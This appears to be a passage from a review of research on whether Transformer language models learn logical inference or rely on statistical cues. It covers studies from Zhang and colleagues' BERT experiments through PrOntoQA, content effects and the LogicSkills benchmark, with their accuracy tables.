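| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
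| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Each model was nearly perfect on the kind of problem it was trained on. At depth six, the model trained on rule-first problems scored 95.5% on rule-first problems but 57.3% on label-first ones. The model trained on label-first problems did even worse when tested on rule-first ones, scoring 66.9% on one-step problems and 53.0% on two-step problems, which is close to guessing.

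Training on a mixture of both kinds brought accuracy back to between 95.6% and 99.9% on new problems from the mixture. But Zhang and colleagues then changed the label-first method slightly, so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs. On these problems, the model trained on the mixture scored 92.5% at depth two, 65.8% at depth four and 55.2% at depth six.

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* concludes that BERT "has not learned to reason". That is too sweeping for the rule-first model, which still got 96.0% of label-first problems right at depth three. Its scores are consistent with a model that can chain a few rules and guesses from other cues when the chain gets long. The conclusion fits the label-first model well, since that model failed on unfamiliar problems that need just one rule.

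### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to statistical features, and their main example is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable, but never the reverse, because existing proofs still work. A problem with more rules is therefore more likely to have the answer "true".

In the rule-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model could therefore get more than 90% of the 80-rule problems right by always answering "true". The share of "true" answers also rises with the number of rules in the label-first data and under equal-probability sampling, but the curve is different in each case. A model that has learned the relationship from one kind of data will therefore make errors on another.

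To test whether BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues balanced the rule-first data so that half of the problems with any given number of rules, up to 80, had the answer "true". They discarded most of the "true" problems that had many rules, so they had to generate far more problems to keep the dataset the same size. If a share p of the problems with some feature have the more common answer, the generator has to produce 1 / (2 × (1 − p)) times as many as the dataset will keep. When p is 92.7%, that is almost seven times as many. Balancing the data for up to 110 rules would have required over 100 times as many, so they stopped at 80 rules, which covers 90% of the problems. They generated 5.6 million problems to do this.

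The table gives accuracy at depth six.

| Trained on | Rule-first test | Balanced rule-first test | Label-first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced rule-first | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The first model's accuracy fell seven points when the number of rules no longer helped predict the answer, so it had been using that number. Training on balanced data with no label-first examples raised accuracy on label-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, which is good evidence that the cue had harmed generalisation. Most of the original gap remained, though, as the balanced model scored 97.0% on rule-first problems.

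Other features could account for the rest. The number of facts is informative for the same reason as the number of rules. Rule length is also informative, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one. Zhang and colleagues measure rule length by the average number of adjectives per rule, counting each fact as a rule with one adjective. Their figures for one group of rule-first problems show that the features are much more informative together.

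| Known about the problem | Share with answer "true" (%) | Problems to generate per problem kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, 2.65 to 2.75 adjectives per rule | 97.5 | 20.0 |
| the same, and 58 rules | 99.1 | 55.6 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can list every such feature, and that removing even the known ones together soon takes too much computation if the method is to generate examples at random and discard some. Evans and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2018 by using groups of four formulas, which removed every cue in a single formula, whether or not anyone had thought of it. Zhang and colleagues' argument leaves open whether a similar construction could work for rules and facts.

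### Did BERT start from pretrained weights?

What the experiment shows about pretraining depends on whether BERT started from its pretrained weights, which Zhang and colleagues never state outright. It very probably did. They call BERT a pretrained language model, and they present their experiment as following Clark and colleagues, who fine-tuned pretrained models. They also trained for 20 epochs with a learning rate of 0.00004, which is typical of fine-tuning.

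If BERT was pretrained, pretraining did not stop it from relying on the number of rules. If it started from random weights, the experiment extends earlier results on Transformers trained from scratch to a larger network and is not evidence about pretraining. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two starting points. Their result is strong evidence that a model can score near 100% on examples sampled like its training data without learning the rule, but weaker evidence about what pretraining can do.

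### The same failure in models that were certainly pretrained

Schlegel and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained Transformers (RoBERTa, XLNet and Electra) to judge whether 15 to 30 English sentences could all be true together. This task is as general as asking whether a statement follows from others.

Schlegel and colleagues defined five fragments of English, each with its own sentence forms, such as "every artist is a beekeeper" or "some beekeeper does not chase any artist". An automatic theorem prover labelled 60,000 random training problems for each fragment. The models averaged between 74% and 94% on new random problems. A simple LSTM classifier did no better than always choosing the more common answer, even on the simplest fragment and after they had tuned its settings. Mul and Zuidema's LSTM had learned a similar language from scratch, but each of its problems only required comparing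 two sentences.

Accuracy held up fairly well on sets of up to 45 sentences in most fragments, but Schlegel and colleagues point out that the longer sets are not harder. The prover needed an average of 3.50 sentences to show a contradiction in the shorter sets and 3.58 in the longer ones. The extra sentences were mostly irrelevant, so the test measured whether a model could ignore them.

The length of the prover's proof is a better measure of difficulty. Schlegel and colleagues trained one set of models on mostly easy contradictions, with proofs of at least six lines, and another on contradictions with proofs of at least 22 lines. They also included sentence sets with no contradiction. The table shows how often the models recognised contradictions with short proofs (at most 12 lines) and long ones (at least 42).

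| Sentence forms in the fragment | Trained on 6+ lines: short | Trained on 6+ lines: long | Trained on 22+ lines: short | Trained on 22+ lines: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns, with "non-" | 98 | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Nouns and verbs | 99 | 74 | 61 | 94 |
| Nouns and relative clauses | 99 | 70 | 33 | 99 |
| The same, with negated clauses | 70 | 42 | 61 | 96 |
| Nouns and verbs, with "non-" | 98 | 70 | 72 | 73 |

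The models trained mostly on easy problems did worse on hard ones, as expected. In every fragment but the last, the models trained on hard problems also did much worse on easy ones. With relative clauses, they recognised 99% of the contradictions with long proofs but only 33% of those with short proofs. Someone who could follow a 42-line proof would have no trouble with a 12-line one, so the models had evidently learned what contradictions of a certain length look like.

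The table overstates the models' ability on some fragments. All of its test problems contain contradictions, so a model that always answered "contradiction" would score 100%. On sentence sets without a contradiction, the models for three of the fragments scored only 50% to 61%, which suggests that they were biased towards answering "contradiction". The evidence is clearest for the fragments with verbs and with relative clauses but no "non-" or negated clauses, where the models got 86% to 90% of the consistent sets right.

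Schlegel and colleagues also built problems around known kinds of contradiction, such as a chain in which all p are q, all q are s, and some p is not s. They made a consistent counterpart by reversing one link of the chain. The two versions look alike on the surface, so this method is close to one that could remove statistical features without discarding data.

RoBERTa learned these constructed problems. Trained on chains of two to six links, it scored 96% on chains of up to ten. But it scored only 54% on random problems from the same fragment, although the constructed problems covered every type of contradiction that can occur there. XLNet and Electra didn't learn the constructed problems at all. So removing the surface cues helped one model learn a rule that extended to longer chains but failed on problems that looked different.

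Part of the failure, however, probably came from gaps in the training data that better data can fill. In the fragment with verbs, the three models averaged 48% on random problems after training only on constructed ones, which covered just one type of contradiction. When Schlegel and colleagues added the constructed problems from the simpler fragment, which supplied other types, RoBERTa scored 88%. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the first figure is an average over three models and the second is for RoBERTa alone.

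*Can Pretrained Language Models (Yet) Reason Deductively?* (2022) also found that pretrained models generalise learned rules poorly and give inconsistent answers after simple changes of wording.

### What would answer the objection

To show convincingly that a transformer has learned logical inference, researchers would need to train it on problems sampled one way and find that it stays accurate, at every depth, on problems sampled in other ways. At least one test set would have to use a sampling method that played no part in designing the training data, because the model in the mixture experiment passed the tests it was trained for but failed the next one. To credit pretraining, researchers would also have to train the same architecture from random weights on the same data and see it fail.

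Clark and colleagues' tests on birds and circuits partly meet the first requirement, because their hand-written rules and new vocabulary change the distribution. The models fell short on the largest circuit problem and the deleted-sentence test. Neither Clark and colleagues nor Schlegel and colleagues reported scores for a Transformer trained from scratch on their data.

Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, tested another kind of change, from one logic dataset to another. They fine-tuned 21 pretrained models on each of four datasets: Clark and colleagues' rules (RuleTaker), Zhang and colleagues' SimpleLogic, the larger-vocabulary LogicNLI, and the handwritten FOLIO. Almost all the models came close to solving RuleTaker and scored above 90% on SimpleLogic. The best scores were 93.9% on LogicNLI and 71.6% on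 FOLIO.

They then froze all the weights of these fine-tuned RoBERTa models and trained only a small new classifier on top for each dataset. If fine-tuning on one dataset had taught a model to reason in general, the frozen network should already contain most of what it needs for the others.

| RoBERTa fine-tuned on | FOLIO | LogicNLI | RuleTaker | SimpleLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (pretraining only) | 32.9 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 61.2 |
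| FOLIO | 55.1 | 27.3 | 60.7 | 62.8 |
| LogicNLI | 36.6 | 68.0 | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| RuleTaker | 40.3 | 36.0 | 99.4 | 62.9 |
| SimpleLogic | 32.9 | 25.4 | 51.0 | 92.4 |
| always the most common answer | 35.3 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The network fine-tuned on SimpleLogic got 51.0% on RuleTaker, no better than guessing, although both datasets test chaining "if … then" rules. Fine-tuning on RuleTaker raised the SimpleLogic score by less than two points. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa showed no useful ability on three of the datasets but scored 61.2% on SimpleLogic. Pirozelli and colleagues suspect that shallow features, such as the number of premises, make SimpleLogic partly solvable without inference.

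The test is strict, and some of the failure may have other causes. RuleTaker counts statements that can't be proved as false, while LogicNLI puts them in a separate class. A network trained to ignore this difference may not keep the information that a new classifier needs. SimpleLogic problems also average 467 words, nearly five times the length of RuleTaker problems. Fine-tuning the whole network on a few examples from the new dataset would have been a less strict test of whether it had learned anything transferable.

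Fine-tuning on one dataset sometimes improved accuracy on another. The largest gain in percentage points came from LogicNLI, which raised RuleTaker accuracy from 50.0% to 69.4%. LogicNLI uses a wider range of logic than RuleTaker and SimpleLogic, so the variety of training problems may matter more than their number. A model fine-tuned directly on RuleTaker still scores 30 points higher.

These results fit the objection well and don't answer it. They come from one encoder, RoBERTa, and Pirozelli and colleagues acknowledge that robust reasoning might appear only in much larger language models. Later, some researchers tested models with billions of weights on formal logic, while others trained small Transformers to write out their proof steps and studied which solutions training can find.

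## 2021 to 2024: Whether next-word prediction alone teaches AND, OR and NOT

In nearly all the experiments so far, models learned logic from problems with known answers. Pretraining uses only text, so any logic it teaches must come from which words tend to follow which. To test whether models can learn logic this way, several researchers trained them from scratch to predict the next symbol in a formal language, where the researchers controlled everything the text contained.

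They were responding to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a model trained only on strings of words cannot learn meaning, because meaning relates the strings to something outside them. The operators of propositional logic make a good test case. Replacing AND with OR, or OR with AND, never makes a formula ungrammatical, and the two differ only in when the result is true. NOT applies to one formula instead of two, so grammar alone is enough to distinguish it from the other two.

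### Four corpora of formulas

Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021), in *AND does not mean OR*, used five different symbols for each of AND, OR and NOT. Nothing in the data marked which symbols were synonyms. A model that had learned the meanings should treat the five AND symbols alike, and differently from the OR symbols. The researchers generated four corpora of 100,000 sentences each, with 5,000 letters.

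| Corpus | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Well-formed | any grammatical formula, including contradictions such as "p and not p" |
| Satisfiable | only formulas that are true in at least one situation |
| Informative | the shortest formula that is true in two chosen situations and false in two others |
| Truth values written out | a satisfiable formula followed by values that make it true, such as "p and not q; p true, q false" |

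The first corpus is a baseline, because its grammar treats AND and OR alike. In the second, the only evidence of their meanings is that some formulas never occur. For example, "p or not p" can appear but "p and not p" cannot. The fourth has a much stronger signal. After "p and q", both letters must be true, while after "p or q", three combinations of truth values are possible. Traylor and colleagues did not consider this corpus realistic and included it as an upper limit on what text could provide.

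They trained two LSTMs and two Transformers on each corpus, five times each, then examined the embeddings, the vectors a network assigns to symbols before it processes any context. They picked one AND, one OR and one NOT as references and matched each of the other 12 operator symbols to the reference whose vector pointed in the most similar direction. They repeated this for all 125 choices of references. Random guessing would score 33%. Embeddings that separated NOT from the other operators but did not distinguish AND from OR would score about 67%, with all four remaining NOTs and about half of the other eight symbols matched correctly.

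Every model separated NOT from AND and OR. Only the smaller Transformer, when trained on the corpus with truth values, completely separated AND from OR. Separation was worst with the well-formed corpus and best with the corpus that included truth values. The Transformers did better with satisfiable formulas than with merely well-formed ones, so they had probably learned something from the absence of contradictions, but the LSTMs showed no such difference.

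The models' generated sentences also suggest that this signal is weak. The larger Transformer wrote contradictions in about 0.7% of its samples, whether it was trained only on satisfiable formulas or on the unfiltered corpus. To avoid "p and not p", a model has to detect that the same letter occurs twice, which takes more than knowing which kinds of symbol usually follow each other.

### How much the negative result covers

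The models had between 192,000 and 545,000 weights, a tiny fraction of BERT's count. Traylor and colleagues kept them small because larger ones quickly overfitted. They also trained the larger Transformer on corpora of 20,000 and 500,000 sentences, and the results barely changed. This is some evidence against a simple shortage of data as the explanation, but the range of corpus sizes was narrow.

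The test is also indirect, because a Transformer updates its vectors in every layer and could start with similar vectors for AND and OR but process them very differently in later layers. The embeddings would have to differ slightly, since identical inputs produce identical results, but a comparison of nearest neighbours might miss a small difference. Traylor and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction might be encoded in higher layers.

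Traylor, Pavlick and Feiman tested inference itself in an earlier version of the project, described in the 2020 workshop slides *Transferring Representations of Logical Connectives*. They pretrained models on 500,000 formulas, fine-tuned them on entailment pairs balanced by the method of Evans and colleagues, and compared them with models that learned the entailment task from scratch. Pretraining helped the Transformer but not the LSTM, and only by reducing the number of labelled pairs needed.

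The presenters also tested basic patterns, such as inferring q from "p" and "if p then q", alongside similar pairs where the conclusion didn't follow. All the models performed poorly, and many heavily favoured one answer. The presenters called the results negative and inconclusive. But this is one of the few experiments that varies only pretraining, and it gives little support to the idea that predicting formulas teaches a model to draw inferences from them.

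### What a perfect learner could recover from text

A small model may fail to learn AND, OR and NOT because the text lacks the information or because training doesn't find it. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied the first possibility by asking what an ideal learner could recover from text.

Merrill and colleagues started from a reply to Bender and Koller. Code often contains tests such as "assert x == 3", and programmers mostly write tests that pass, so a large collection of code includes many true statements that two expressions have the same value. Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner that can ask, for any two expressions in any context, whether their values are equal.

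Such a learner can succeed if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property called strong transparency. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as the expression, then uses that string's number in the order to represent the value. Two expressions then get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

Without strong transparency, the task can be impossible. In the paper's example, programs compare a number n with a secret number M, which may be infinite, and the learner has to decide when "n < M" has the same value as "True". Each question covers one value of n. If the learner has asked about every value up to 1,000 and the answer was always yes, M could still be 1,001 or infinite, and these cases differ once n reaches 1,001. However many yes answers the learner gets, M could still be a larger finite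 number or infinite.

This negative result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies to one family of artificial languages, and a learner counts as failing if it makes a single error in any context. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be even harder, but they don't prove it.

### Training on equations between formulas

Formulas built only from T (true), F (false) and the operators are strongly transparent, so an ideal learner could work out their values from equations. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2023), Wu, Merrill and colleagues tested whether Transformers do this. They trained two models, each with about 87 million weights, from scratch on 819.2 million lines such as "(T and F) = (F or F)", in which both sides always had the same value. Neither side was ever just T or F, so no line directly gave the value of a formula. One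 model predicted the next symbol, like GPT-2, and the other predicted hidden symbols, like RoBERTa.

Wu and colleagues then tested the model in two ways on new formulas from the same grammar. In one test, they froze the model and trained a small classifier on its vectors to predict whether two formulas had the same value. In the other, they did no further training and checked whether the model gave T or F the higher probability in the gap of an equation such as "(F or F) = (T and ___)". Guessing scores 50% on both tests.

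| Test | Predicts next symbol | Predicts hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a simple summary of each formula | 98.8 | 50.1 |
| Classifier that can weigh every position | 100.0 | 63.8 |
| Filling the gap | 97.0 | 95.4 |

The same classifiers scored about 50% on networks with random weights, so the classifiers had not simply learned the task themselves. To get the higher scores found on trained networks, a model must treat AND and OR differently. This result is much more positive than that of Traylor and colleagues, although the training text never stated a formula's truth value.

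Wu and colleagues' model had about 230 times as many weights as the larger Transformer of Traylor and colleagues, and about 8,000 times as many training lines. They trained it on equations and tested it on whole formulas instead of single symbols. The choice of test matters, because the model that predicts hidden symbols scored at chance on the first test but above 95% on the third. A model that fails an embedding test could still have a similar ability.

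However, Wu and colleagues found that the equations had to be accompanied by others that look redundant, because scale alone was not enough. The figures are for the model that predicts the next symbol, on the first test.

| Equations in the training text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| a = b | 50.5 |
| a = b and b = a | 50.3 |
| a = b, a = a and b = b | 92.7 |
| all four | 98.8 |

Trained on only the first kind of equation, a model with 87 million weights learned nothing the classifier could detect. Wu and colleagues think the extra lines help a model learn what "=" means. Ordinary text has no such regularity, since a writer who states that corgis are the cutest dogs doesn't also state that corgis are corgis.

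Wu and colleagues also changed the language so that "not T" reverses the meaning of T in certain other parts of the formula. The model that predicts the next symbol fell to 79.9% on the first test, and the other model now scored no better than chance on any of the three tests. Meaning in English can depend on context too. Superman is Clark Kent, but Lois Lane can believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is. They trained classifiers on pretrained GPT-2 and BERT to detect when swapping two such names changes a sentence's meaning. The classifiers scored 50% and 51% on sentences where the verb gave no easy cue.

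In the positive result, the models learned to evaluate formulas, which is like working out a single row of a truth table. A formula made of T and F has one value, which a model can compute starting from its innermost parts. Deciding whether "p or q" entails "q" requires considering several combinations of truth values for p and q, and the language had no such variables. Nobody tested whether the models could use their ability to evaluate formulas to check an inference.

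### How entailment could show up in sentence probabilities

In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) argued that, because of people's habits of speech, how often one sentence follows another depends partly on whether one entails the other. They argued that a model with perfect next-word predictions would reproduce this pattern.

Their argument begins with a simple speaker, who knows which situation holds and picks at random among the sentences that are true in it. Suppose the speaker can say "p", "q" or "p and q", or can stop, and that all four combinations of truth values are equally likely. The table shows the probability that the speaker says two particular sentences in a row.

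| Situation | "p and q", then "p and q" | "p and q", then "p" | "p", then "p" | "p", then "p and q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and q both true | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| only p true | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| p false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| average over all four | 1/64 | 1/64 | 5/64 | 1/64 |

A sentence x entails a sentence y exactly when the speaker is as likely to say x and then y as to say x twice. For example, "p and q" entails "p", because "p" is true in every situation where "p and q" is. After "p and q", the speaker is therefore as likely to say "p" as to repeat "p and q". After "p", the speaker is five times as likely to repeat it as to say "p and q", because there is a situation where only p is true. That situation is a countermodel, so "p" does not entail "p and q".

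Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, Merrill and colleagues next assumed speakers who try to be informative and brief. After saying x, such a speaker says y with a probability proportional to

exp(α × information that y adds − cost of y)

where α sets how much the speaker cares about being informative, and the cost could be the sentence's length. The key assumption is that listeners fully absorb everything they hear. If x entails y, then y adds no information after x, and its probability depends only on its cost.

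The remaining problem is that text doesn't show costs. But saying y twice never adds information either, so how often speakers repeat y, compared with stopping after y, depends only on the cost of y. This gives the test for entailment:

P(x, then y) / P(x, then stop) = P(y, then y) / P(y, then stop)

For example, "I have a cat" is as redundant after "I have two cats" as it is after "I have a cat", and the two ratios are equal.

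This shows that the information could be in the text, but not that a model can extract it. Merrill and colleagues estimated how many sentences it would take to measure these probabilities by counting. For four-word sentences, it would take about 10 billion, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and each extra word multiplies the requirement by 21. Ten-word sentences would require about 10 million times GPT-3's data.

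A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but people rarely say the same sentence twice in a row. Training therefore does little to make a model's estimates of the probability of such repetition accurate. Merrill and colleagues recovered entailment better than chance in an artificial language with seven possible utterances, using a simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two. They doubted that this would work for English with the large language models of the time.

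They later published a correction noting that the two ratios can also be equal when y almost contradicts x. A sentence that is false in most of the remaining situations can be very informative in the few where it is true, and these two effects can cancel out. The equation is therefore not an exact test, even for an ideal model and ideal speakers.

### Testing the theory on real language models

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the equation to pretrained models ranging from a small GPT-2 to Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. They scored each sentence pair by the logarithm of the left side minus the logarithm of the right side, which should be near zero for entailment and higher otherwise. On four collections of everyday inferences, the scores separated entailed from non-entailed pairs well above chance, and better models generally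 did so more accurately. But entailed pairs had higher scores than non-entailed ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences that followed logically from the five before them, and found rates between 0.24% and 1.88%, depending on the source. They estimated that under the theory the rate should be a few in 100,000 at most. About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions, often for emphasis, and 36% were summaries or conclusions.

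The reversed test is weaker evidence of logical knowledge than the original would have been. It mostly measures how likely the second sentence is after the first, and a sentence can be likely because it shares the first one's words or topic. The researchers compared their results with a sentence-length baseline, which doesn't rule this out.

The original direction did hold for "and" and "or". "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia" but not "I saw James and Olivia". The models' scores were lower for the "or" sentences, as the theory predicts. People have little reason to say "or" when they already know which half is true. This is the closest match between the theory and the operators that Traylor and colleagues studied. But all 1,800 test pairs follow one template, so the result could depend on the wording of these sentences.

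### Learning "and" and "or" from images

In *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language* (2023), Portelance, Frank and Jurafsky trained a model on pictures as well as text. It learned to answer about 700,000 questions on scenes of coloured blocks. They then tested it on a new form of question, such as "Are there cubes that are purple or rubber?". In training, "or" had occurred only in counting questions, so the model had never answered "yes" or "no" to a question containing it.

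The models did better than chance with both "and" and "or". The training data used "or" inclusively, to cover cases where both descriptions applied, and the models at first answered that way. As training continued, they increasingly answered "no" when asked whether an object was purple or rubber if it was both, and three of the five training runs came to prefer this exclusive reading. When Portelance and colleagues removed every question with "and" from the training data, the models kept the inclusive reading about 70% of the time. The researchers concluded that a model learns each word partly by contrast with the other.

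Like the written-out truth values in Traylor and colleagues' fourth corpus, the pictures show which situation holds. Training also supplied the right answer to every question, which next-word prediction on ordinary text does not do. The model was a recurrent network, not a Transformer, and its image-processing component had been pretrained on ordinary photographs. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn "and" and "or" without built-in logic, but not how much of this a Transformer could learn from text.

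## 2022 to 2026: How large pretrained models do on formal logic

Researchers who test a large pretrained model usually can't see or change its training text, so they can only control the test problems. A right answer may therefore come from memory, which is rarely a problem with small models. A model can say that cats are mammals without using any premises. Useful tests separate inference from remembered content, for example by using invented words or problems where the logical answer conflicts with common knowledge.

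### Chains of invented categories

Saparov and He (2022) built such a test, PrOntoQA, in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. Each problem describes a chain of categories and asks a true-or-false question about one individual. In their example, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals and are not herbivorous, and Fae is a cat, and the question is whether Fae is not herbivorous. Every proof repeats one rule, that "all f are g" and "a is f" together imply "a is g".

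The problems come in three versions. The fictional version uses made-up names such as "wumpus". The false version uses real words but links them at random, so it may state that all mammals are cats. The true version agrees with the real world. A model that relied only on the premises would do equally well on all three.

Saparov and He tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models in September 2022, with 400 problems for each combination of settings. The prompt contained eight solved examples with their proof steps, and the model had to write out its own steps before answering. The sentences followed a simple grammar, so a program could turn each step back into logic and check it. The researchers could therefore tell whether a wrong answer came from an invalid step or from a valid step that didn't help reach the answer. For example, "Fae is a mammal" follows from the premises but doesn't help to settle whether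 Fae is herbivorous.

The best model, text-davinci-002, usually applied the rule correctly but had trouble planning proofs. On five-step problems with fictional names, 93.2% of its steps were valid applications of the rule and 5.9% were invalid. But when the premises of five-step problems came in the reverse of the order the proof needed, its accuracy fell to chance. The first error in a failed proof was usually a valid step in the wrong direction, and the longer the model stayed off the right path, the less likely it was to return.

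The model was slightly less accurate on the false version than on the fictional one. It was much more accurate on the true version, and its accuracy there did not drop between three and five steps, because it used what it already knew to skip some steps. A test built only on real facts would have overstated its reasoning ability.

These results are weaker evidence for the benefit of pretraining than one might expect. Of the six models that Saparov and He tried, only text-davinci-002 beat chance, and OpenAI had trained it further on human feedback. The original GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, did not beat chance, but neither did text-davinci-001, which had also been trained further. Saparov and He could not identify why text-davinci-002 did better. One possible reason is simply that it accepted inputs about twice as long.

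### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

If all students read and some people who read are professors, it doesn't follow that some students are professors, because the professors who read may not be students. Most people see this quickly, but many of them accept the same argument when "are professors" becomes "write essays", because the conclusion is then believable. Psychologists call this a content effect.

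Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested whether a problem's content affects language models' reasoning as it does people's, in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. The revised version covers five models and nearly a thousand human participants. The researchers wrote new problems because the classic ones appear all over the internet, and they filled each logical form with believable, unbelievable or nonsense content.

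On two-premise arguments like the one about students, all five models were significantly more accurate when the conclusion's believability matched the argument's validity (p ≤ 0.01 for each). Like people, the models mostly erred by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The answers of two models, Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2, depended mainly on believability and little on validity. The effect of content depended on difficulty, though: on a simpler task, in which a model had to infer from "puddles are bigger than seas" that seas are smaller than puddles, accuracy was high and content made no significant difference.

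The third task was a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the solver must choose which to turn over to check the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. Both people and models did better with realistic rules, such as one requiring passengers who travel abroad to show a passport. The advantage was significant in three of the five models and marginal in the other two.

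Flan-PaLM 2 is the large PaLM 2 after training to follow instructions, which makes the two models a fairly clean comparison. They performed quite similarly, so the instruction training did not remove the bias. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models either copy human mistakes from their training text or learn to expect believable statements because most text consists of them. They did not test either explanation, but under both, the bias comes from pretraining. Knowledge from pretraining can therefore raise or lower a logic score, depending on whether the right answer is believable.

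Content effects have remained an active concern. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), researchers have since found them in several inference rules of propositional logic. A 2026 competition even built a penalty for them into its scoring. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes it, the contest used 960 two-premise arguments, balanced between valid and invalid and between believable and unbelievable, and scored each entry as

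score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

An entry whose answers don't depend on believability keeps its full accuracy, while a content effect of 1.72 cuts the score in half.

### Logical form and likelihood

Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, used 24 logical forms to test whether a pretrained model's performance on logic problems depends on how closely they resemble its training text. Half of the forms are valid and half are fallacies. A third use "must", a third use "may" and a third use neither. Wang and Shi filled every form with the same 1,000 pairs of everyday statements, such as "Jane is watching a show" and "John is reading a book", so only the logic varies between forms.

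For ten models with public weights, they measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the immediate answer and recorded the share that went to the correct answer. The table gives this share as a percentage for two of the best models, along with human accuracy.

| Argument | Valid? | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p or q; not p; so q | yes | 96 | 61 | 69 |
| if not p then q; not p; so q | yes | 87 | 77 | 90 |
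| if not p then q; not q; so p | yes | 2 | 52 | 63 |
| p or q; q; so not p | no | 76 | 88 | 59 |
| if not p then q; q; so not p | no | 65 | 66 | 23 |
| if not p then q; p; so not q | no | 81 | 79 | 41 |

The first row also includes the version of the argument in which "not q" leads to p. Because "p or q" means the same as "if not p then q", this version is logically the same inference as the argument in the third row. Yet Mixtral fell from 96% to 2% when the wording changed from "or" to "if", which would not happen if it worked out truth conditions.

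Likelihood explained little of the variation in accuracy. Wang and Shi found that questions with lower perplexity got better answers, but the correlation was only −0.09. When they replaced the everyday statements with nonsense such as "Lucille is sweeling prandates", perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30. Accuracy changed inconsistently, and the differences between logical forms mostly persisted.

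This rules out only the simplest version of the sceptic's account. Perplexity measures how familiar the words of a question are, but it is a poor guide to how often people argue in that pattern. Text may well contain many more arguments of the second kind in the table than of the third, and a model could have learned the common pattern without the rare one.

Wang and Shi also tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to write long reasoning before it answers. On a sample of 2,000 questions, it got 92.6% right overall and 100% on forms without "must" or "may", but only 77.3% on "must" questions. These scores aren't directly comparable with the other models' scores, because o1 answered in text and the other models gave no reasoning.

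### Translation, countermodels and validity

*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) divides formal logic into separate skills. One is translating a sentence into a formula. For example, "all raths are uffish" becomes "for every x, if x is a rath then x is uffish". Another is judging validity, where a model reads three to five premises and picks which of six statements must be true.

The remaining skill is building a countermodel. For example, the argument "all F are G; a is G; so a is F" is invalid, and one countermodel has two objects, 0 and 1. Only 0 is F, both objects are G, and "a" names 1, so both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

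Rabern and colleagues wrote the translation and validity problems both in English and in nonsense words from Lewis Carroll. The countermodel problems use only symbols. Z3, a program that decides whether formulas can be true together, verified all the problems. Each condition had 300 problems, and the figures are percentages of correct answers from mid-2025.

| Model | Validity, English | Validity, nonsense | Translation, English | Translation, nonsense | Countermodels |
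|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 97 | 95 | 85 | 82 | 89 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94 | 96 | 76 | 71 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 96 | 79 | 76 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86 | 84 | 69 | 66 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 87 | 72 | 74 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 15 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 76 | 81 | 81 | 80 | 35 |
| Phi-4 | 73 | 80 | 57 | 51 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 46 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

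The models' average validity scores were nearly the same in English (81.1%) and in nonsense words (82.8%), so the models were not relying on knowledge about what the sentences describe.

Models did much worse at constructing countermodels than at judging validity. GPT-4o picked out the valid conclusion in 85% of the English problems but could refute an invalid argument with a countermodel in only 10% of cases. Formatting explains only a minority of the failures, since 72.7% of the wrong answers were complete, well-formed situations that didn't refute the argument, typically because they made a premise false. This makes the validity scores harder to interpret, because five of the six statements in each validity problem don't follow, and the exact way to reject one is to see that a countermodel exists. Rabern and colleagues conclude that most models judge validity by surface patterns that approximate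 logic.

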